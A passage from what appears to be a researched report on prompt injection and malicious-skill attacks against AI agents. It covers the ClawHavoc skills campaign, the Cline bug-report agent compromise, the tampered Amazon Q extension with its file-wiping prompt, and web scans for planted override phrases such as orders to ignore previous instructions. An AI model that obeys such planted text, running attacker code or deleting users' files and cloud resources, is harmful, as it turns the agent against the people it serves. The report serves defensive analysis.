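Vendors also argue that the user accepted the risk. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Anthropic gave Wiz this answer about misleading approval requests, while Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the same flaw critical or high-severity and fixed it. The argument is reasonable when users understand what they are agreeing to, but much weaker when the product's default settings made the decision. For this reason, Meged tested default configurations in the vendors' own repositories,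 where nobody could blame the results on a customer's mistake.

Vendors have a practical reason to exclude some injection attacks from their disclosure policies. If some new wording can always fool the model, a company could pay for examples forever without being able to fix the problem. But an out-of-scope report may still describe a serious risk to users, and no one then has a clear duty to fix it or warn them.

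Attackers can also inject prompts through services that agents read. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A fake error report could lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, calling it "technically not defensible", and blocked one specific piece of text. Sentry has a fair point that it can't predict which instructions a model will follow, but it could still mark which parts of a report outsiders can write. This would protect users only if the agent's harness treated those parts differently.

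Responsibility is clearer for Plugin4Shell. Only the agent can check what ended up on the user's disk, so its maker has to add the check. GitHub replied that its own platform blocks the misleading names, but according to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.

For build pipelines, the vendor and the customer each control part of the risk. The vendor chooses the defaults and has to make the harness enforce the limits it advertises. The customer decides which credentials the agent can reach and whether strangers can start it. OpenAI split its own workflow into isolated jobs, but maintainers of projects with similar workflows have to find out about the problem and make the change themselves.

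## Malicious skills and incidents in real use

Attackers have already used coding agents and general agents to reach real users. The best-documented cases are malicious OpenClaw skills and tampered releases of two coding agents, Cline and Amazon Q. Each case relied at least partly on ordinary malware or stolen credentials, so prompt injection doesn't fully explain any of them.

### ClawHavoc

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry, where people publish skills for others to install. Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on it and reported on February 1 that 341 were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

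The campaign's skills were advertised for tasks like tracking cryptocurrency or summarizing YouTube videos. Their documentation looked professional but listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program was malware. On a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. The Windows version came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't inspect.

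According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill required only one text file and an account more than a week old. The attackers inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones.

Some of the other six skills needed no extra download. One was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's private settings to the attacker. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market and a backdoor that opened when someone ran a search.

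ClawHavoc was prompt injection where the planted installation instructions misled an agent into installing the program, and ordinary social engineering where the user followed them. Koi examined the packages but not the victims' computers, so its audit can't show which happened more often or how many people lost anything.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found the same fake-prerequisite trick in 607 (86.3%). It describes most of the sample as conventional malware in a new kind of package. A few skills targeted the model instead, including two that rewrote the agent's identity and goals. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) also reports skills in real use that change what an agent does in later sessions, as expected from the experiments on persistent instructions.

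### How many skills are malicious

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from well under 1% to more than a third. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites an early estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed were malicious. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports at least 1,184 malicious skills. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Antiy traced them to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

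*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco statement from March that the campaign had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of the registry. That percentage fits a registry of about 4,000 skills, but Koi had already counted more than 10,700 by mid-February, which would make the share about 7%.

Later studies examined far more skills. *SKILLLITE* describes one that looked for malicious behavior in skills from several public registries. *MalSkills* (2026) ran a detector on skills from seven registries and had people check everything it flagged. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) analyzed a copy of ClawHub from April 20, then ran suspicious skills and reviewed them by hand.

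| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16 | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 8% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% |
| Study cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |

The shares may have fallen without attackers losing interest, because the registries grew quickly, the later studies covered different collections, and each study had its own standard of proof. In Koi's second count, the number of malicious skills had more than doubled while their share had fallen.

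A few prolific accounts can also change the result a lot. Two publishers published 552 of the 627 malicious skills in the April copy of ClawHub. Without them, the share of malicious skills would have been about 0.1%. Some counts treat copies as separate skills. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, counted a skill again if someone had republished it under another name. There wasn't time to review everything the detector flagged, so 76 is a minimum.

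The highest figures probably count more than deliberately harmful skills. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives a "36.8% malicious-skill rate" for ClawHub, about three times Koi's first figure. The rate may be that high because it also includes skills with security weaknesses. Chang, Narajala and Habler, of Cisco, cite research that found at least one vulnerability in 26% of 31,000 skills, but a vulnerability can be an honest mistake.

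Chang and colleagues also ran a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw, described the skill as vulnerable, and used the test to introduce Cisco's free skill scanner. Testing one selected skill can show what such a skill does on OpenClaw, but not how common such skills are.

Automatic scanners can't reliably identify malicious skills either. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that three security scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 ClawHub skills they had all checked (38%). Of the 620 skills that the *MalSkills* detector flagged, manual review cleared 220. But the same study found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks, so a skill that passes a registry's checks may still be malicious.

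None of these counts measures the number of victims. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of skills received 47% of downloads, while 78% of skills had no stars or comments. One popular malicious skill might therefore reach thousands of people while hundreds of others reach hardly anyone. Download figures would help estimate the number of victims only if attackers hadn't inflated them.

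### The Cline package

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers set up Claude Code in their build pipeline to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could start Claude Code by filing a report, and it could run commands.

In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) explained how an instruction in a report's title could make Claude run an attacker's code. The job that ran Claude had few permissions, but it shared stored files with the nightly job that published new versions of Cline. An attacker could replace those files to get code into the nightly job and steal the publishing credentials. Khan tested the injection on his own copy of the project, and it worked every time.

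Khan reported the problem on January 1 and followed up several times without getting an answer. He disclosed it publicly on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour. By then it had been exposed for 50 days. Khan had also found failures in the project's logs from January 31 to February 3 that suggested someone had already tampered with the stored files.

Cline then tried to replace its publishing credentials. Rizwan (2026) admits in *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, that staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line program. On February 10, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old ones.

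On February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline. The only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer without asking. The security company StepSecurity noticed the release 14 minutes later because a person's account had published it instead of Cline's usual automated process (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Cline published a clean version about eight hours after the bad one.

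By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the bad version about 4,000 times. One person or build system may download a package repeatedly, so this figure doesn't measure how many users were affected. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the script worked on at least some machines. Cline's extension for code editors, which had passed 5 million installs, was unaffected.

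Rizwan calls the addition harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and he reports no stolen user data. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because it can run commands and keep working in the background. He also cites a serious flaw in older versions, but the script installed the latest version, which presumably had the fix. Rizwan is probably right that this release did little damage, but the attacker could have used the same access to install something much worse.

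The attack on Cline's users was ordinary software tampering, because the script could run without any model following planted text. A misled model probably helped the attacker get the token, and Rizwan presents the bug-report agent as the explanation. But neither he nor Khan identifies the bug report that the attacker used. Khan thought the agent was the most obvious route but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database is therefore right to say that the attacker "reportedly" exploited prompt injection.

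If the usual explanation is correct, Cline is the clearest known case of the pipeline attacks that researchers later demonstrated against the vendors' own repositories. Injecting a prompt into one agent would have allowed the attacker to reach thousands of machines, even though their owners had never let an agent read a stranger's bug report.

### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, someone tampered with the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the cause was a GitHub token with too many permissions in the system that built the extension. The attacker used the token to add code to the project, and the next release automatically included that code.

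SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a person who claimed responsibility for the tampering said he had submitted a proposed change on July 13 and received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". The tampered version of the extension, 1.84.0, came out on July 17. According to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), an archived news report, Amazon was unaware of the problem until outside researchers contacted it on July 23. Amazon released a clean version the next day.

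The added code contained a prompt telling Amazon Q to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). The code was supposed to start the agent with this prompt when the user opened the editor, but a syntax error kept it from ever running properly. AWS found no changes to customers' systems.

AWS doesn't report how many people installed version 1.84.0. News reports often mention more than 964,000 installations, which is the extension's total since its release and includes people who never had the tampered version.

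The attacker wanted a model to follow unauthorized instructions. Tampered software would have passed these to the agent as if they were a request from the user, so filtering outside text such as web pages or bug reports wouldn't have helped. The incident doesn't show whether the model would have obeyed, because it never received the prompt.

### Why tallies mix malware and injection

The three cases need different remedies, though all could reasonably count as attacks on AI agents. Checking software releases would protect users from the tampered versions of Cline and Amazon Q, even if the models remained easy to inject. Better training against injection might have stopped Cline's bug-report agent from running an attacker's code, but it would not protect a person who installs Atomic Stealer by hand.

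Researchers mix these attacks in their tallies partly because they count what they can observe. A registry scan finds a malicious package but doesn't show whether a person or an agent will follow its instructions. An incident database usually has one entry for the whole chain of events, even if only one step involved injection. Researchers could record separately how the attacker first got in, whether a model followed planted text, and what did the damage. In Cline's case, the attacker probably got in through a bug report, a model probably followed the planted text, and an ordinary installation script did the damage.

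### Planted instructions on the public web

Scans of web pages look directly for planted text, so they come closer to measuring how often an agent might encounter an injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched pages at 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and articles about the subject.

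They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that opened 200 random pages from this collection would have about a 0.16% chance of encountering at least one injection. The earlier probability example assumed a rate more than a thousand times higher, with one hostile item in every hundred outside items.

Most of the injections weren't meant to harm users either. Site operators had planted about 80% of them on their own sites, often to disrupt or identify programs that copy their pages. Khodayari and colleagues then added pages from two other search services, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. Of these, 13 were meant to steal data, 157 to make a system run harmful commands, and 8,469 to make the model produce nonsense. Models asked to summarize such pages obeyed the planted text in at most 8% of trials.

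These figures suggest that casual browsing rarely exposes an agent to a serious injection, but they are a poor guide to the risk of a targeted attack. The scan could find only text that contained one of its search phrases, so it could miss attacks like the one AI Now demonstrated, which used documentation with no openly harmful instruction. It also didn't cover emails and private messages, which general agents routinely read.

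Google also scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl for phrases common in prompt injections. Its Gemini model sorted the results, and people then checked them. Google found pranks, advertising and attempts to keep AI systems away, along with a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the attacks looked crude, and several seemed to be experiments by website owners.

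Google reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but published no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares this scan with one by the security company Forcepoint. Neither scan found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organized tools.

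### Restrictions and OpenClaw's default settings

In March 2026, China restricted the use of OpenClaw in state bodies and banks. One compromised agent there could expose a lot of sensitive data, which is a good reason to act before knowing how common attacks are. The restrictions are therefore not evidence that attacks were already common.

The Register criticized OpenClaw 2.0 for still leaving the sandbox off by default. This matters for malicious skills because, as Unit 42 points out, a skill has the same authority as the agent, so once installed it can use any files and accounts the agent can.

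Sandboxing agents by default would have protected users from some of the skills Koi found and reduced the harm from ClawHavoc. For example, the fake weather tool could not have sent the agent's settings to its author if the sandbox had blocked unfamiliar network addresses. But ClawHavoc's main trick was to get users to install malware by following a skill's instructions, and a sandbox around the agent would have stopped this only when the agent, rather than the user, did the installing.

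### Why incidents may go unreported

An attack appears in a list of known incidents only if somebody notices it, connects it to the agent and makes it public. A person whose passwords are stolen may never suspect a skill they installed weeks earlier. If an agent deletes a folder or leaks a file, its user may assume the model made a mistake. A company that finds the cause may fix it without disclosing it.

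Nobody has measured what fraction of incidents get through all these steps, so the number of public cases is very weak evidence of the real total. Five public cases would correspond to about 500 real ones if one in a hundred gets through, but only about ten if half do.

By July 15, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills in the April copy of ClawHub could still be identified through the registry's public records. Removing the skills protected new users, but it may have made it harder for earlier victims to find out what they had installed.

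The cases that become public are probably the clumsier ones. The Cline attacker's release stood out from all the earlier ones, and the Amazon Q attacker made a programming error. Amazon still took six days to learn about a change that was visible in a public repository. An attacker who used Cline's stolen token more carefully might have escaped notice for much longer.

There are reasons to doubt that a huge number of serious attacks remain hidden. Koi and StepSecurity sell security products, so they benefit from finding and publicizing attacks, as do many other companies. Stolen money and deleted databases are also hard to hide indefinitely. If prompt injection were already emptying thousands of companies' accounts, some of those companies would probably have traced the cause by now.

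But a low number of attacks so far would not show that the agents are hard to attack. Criminals may have had easier ways to make money, such as persuading people to install Atomic Stealer. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate more of their own work. The rise in Codex users suggests that the number of possible targets is also growing fast.
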